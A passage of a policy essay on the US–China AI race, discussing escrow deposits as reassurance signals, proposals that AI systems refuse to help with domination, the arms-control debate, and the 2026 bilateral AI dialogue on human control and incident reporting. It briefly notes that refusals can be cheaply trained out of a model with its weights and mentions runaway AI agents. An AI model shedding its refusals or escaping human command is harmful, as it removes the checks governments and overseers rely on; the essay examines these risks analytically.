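The second weakness is that an expensive gesture doesn't necessarily show good faith, though in ordinary life it often does. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to any American government, and that dominating the world is worth another 500 to an aggressive one. If a reassuring gesture costs 40, both kinds of government will pay for it. If it costs 60, only the aggressive one will. A refundable deposit of 600 works much better, because a restrained government would get it all back, while an aggressive one would lose 600 to gain the 500 from domination.

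A third party that the United States could not overpower would have to hold the deposit in escrow. The deposit would also have to stay large relative to the American economy. If AI made that economy ten times larger, a deposit worth a tenth of today's output would be worth only a hundredth of the new total. Patell and Guest still consider reducible costs one of the more promising signals, because they don't depend on voters or foreign governments being willing to punish a broken promise.

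Tan also proposes escrow, though to prevent accidents rather than conquest. A developer would deposit money before deploying a system and lose it if the system had no independent safety certificate. Only the deploying side would pay, so the penalty would not cancel out. In his formula, a penalty of 100 for misalignment would raise the minimum prize from 1.1 back to about 12. To make the leader take full account of the harm to both countries, the penalty would have to be twice the damage each would suffer. Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks a smaller sum would still help.

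A stronger kind of promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make domination impossible. The guarantee might rest on American AI systems lacking the abilities needed for domination, or refusing to help with it even if the government asked. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A system that only did ordinary research might still invent something that could be used as a weapon. The guarantee would also have to pass from each AI system to the successors it helped build. If each generation had a 95% chance of preserving it, its chance of lasting ten generations would be about 60%.

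In the near term, Patell and Guest would combine weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which describe how an AI should behave. American officials could keep explaining their intentions to rivals and learn from those talks whether the rivals believe them. These assurances might not have to last forever, since a rival may expect to catch up eventually. The measures could make a preventive attack less likely, but they are a poor substitute for a sufficiency threshold because they would not give the weaker country a way to protect itself.

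### The dispute over arms control

Some American analysts think that limits on AI would mostly help China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of later agreements as precedents. They also argue that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in the best models and chips.

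They also think that AI is the wrong kind of thing to limit by treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon. Dodge and Hochberg would have the United States develop AI as quickly as possible and deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools, cloud services and skilled people. They say that this leverage has a half-life of five to ten years, meaning that half of it would be gone by then. (The estimate comes from a part of the article that, by their own account, the AI model Claude largely wrote.)

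Their argument about cheating is strongest if the winner takes everything, because a country that cheated successfully would never face the consequences. But it also counts against their own policy of export controls. They describe servers sent to the wrong buyers, Chinese organisations looking for restricted chips through cloud services, and Chinese customers who kept using OpenAI's models after the company had barred them. A government that can't detect this kind of evasion will struggle to enforce either a treaty or export controls. The controls do have the advantage that the United States can impose them without China's consent.

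Racing ahead could also give China a stronger reason to sabotage American projects, and Dodge and Hochberg don't explain how "technical overmatch" would prevent this. Their argument is stronger against a treaty that caps AI capabilities than against narrower agreements, such as a promise to warn each other about accidents, which would do the United States little harm even if China broke it.

Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, question whether the United States has to win. They argue that Chinese dominance in AI would not threaten the country's existence, because American nuclear weapons would keep it secure. A gap in AI would matter only if it undermined American security, and their main test is whether China could threaten the American homeland. In Tan's terms, they deny that the winner takes everything, because the second-place country would keep its independence.

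This is close to a sufficiency standard for the United States, though Lonergan and Jensen don't say how large a gap would be too large. That depends on whether American nuclear forces could survive an attack by a country with much better AI. Their test also barely covers allies, whom they want to take more responsibility for their own defence. Their strategy of "restraint" means avoiding military commitments abroad, whereas Patell and Guest use the word to mean a promise not to dominate other countries.

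Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to try to lead in AI, mainly by investing at home. They are wary of using trade restrictions to hold China back, because China can respond with its own. According to CSIS, China controls 98% of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in electronics, and processes 90% of rare earth minerals. It restricted exports of critical minerals once during a trade dispute, then relented. Dodge and Hochberg's plan therefore depends on the United States withstanding Chinese restrictions for longer than China can withstand American ones.

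### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in principle to a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Officials had held the first session by the time Xi visited Washington in September, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. In statements issued after the visit, both governments promised another exchange in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

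On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own. This agreement is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

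Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when they would take effect. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the dialogue held a separate session in November.

The incident channel was also unfinished. In mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. The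 channel could stop a government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, which would be useful however the race turns out.

None of this has yet changed the reasons to race. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips over China's objections, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). After the meeting, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins," as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Under that assumption, there can be no sufficiency threshold in Tan's model.

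The plan to share testing methods is more relevant to the race than the agreement on military AI. If each government were confident that the other would not release an untested system, it would have less to lose by finishing its own tests. By the end of November, neither government appeared to have announced any agreed tests. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
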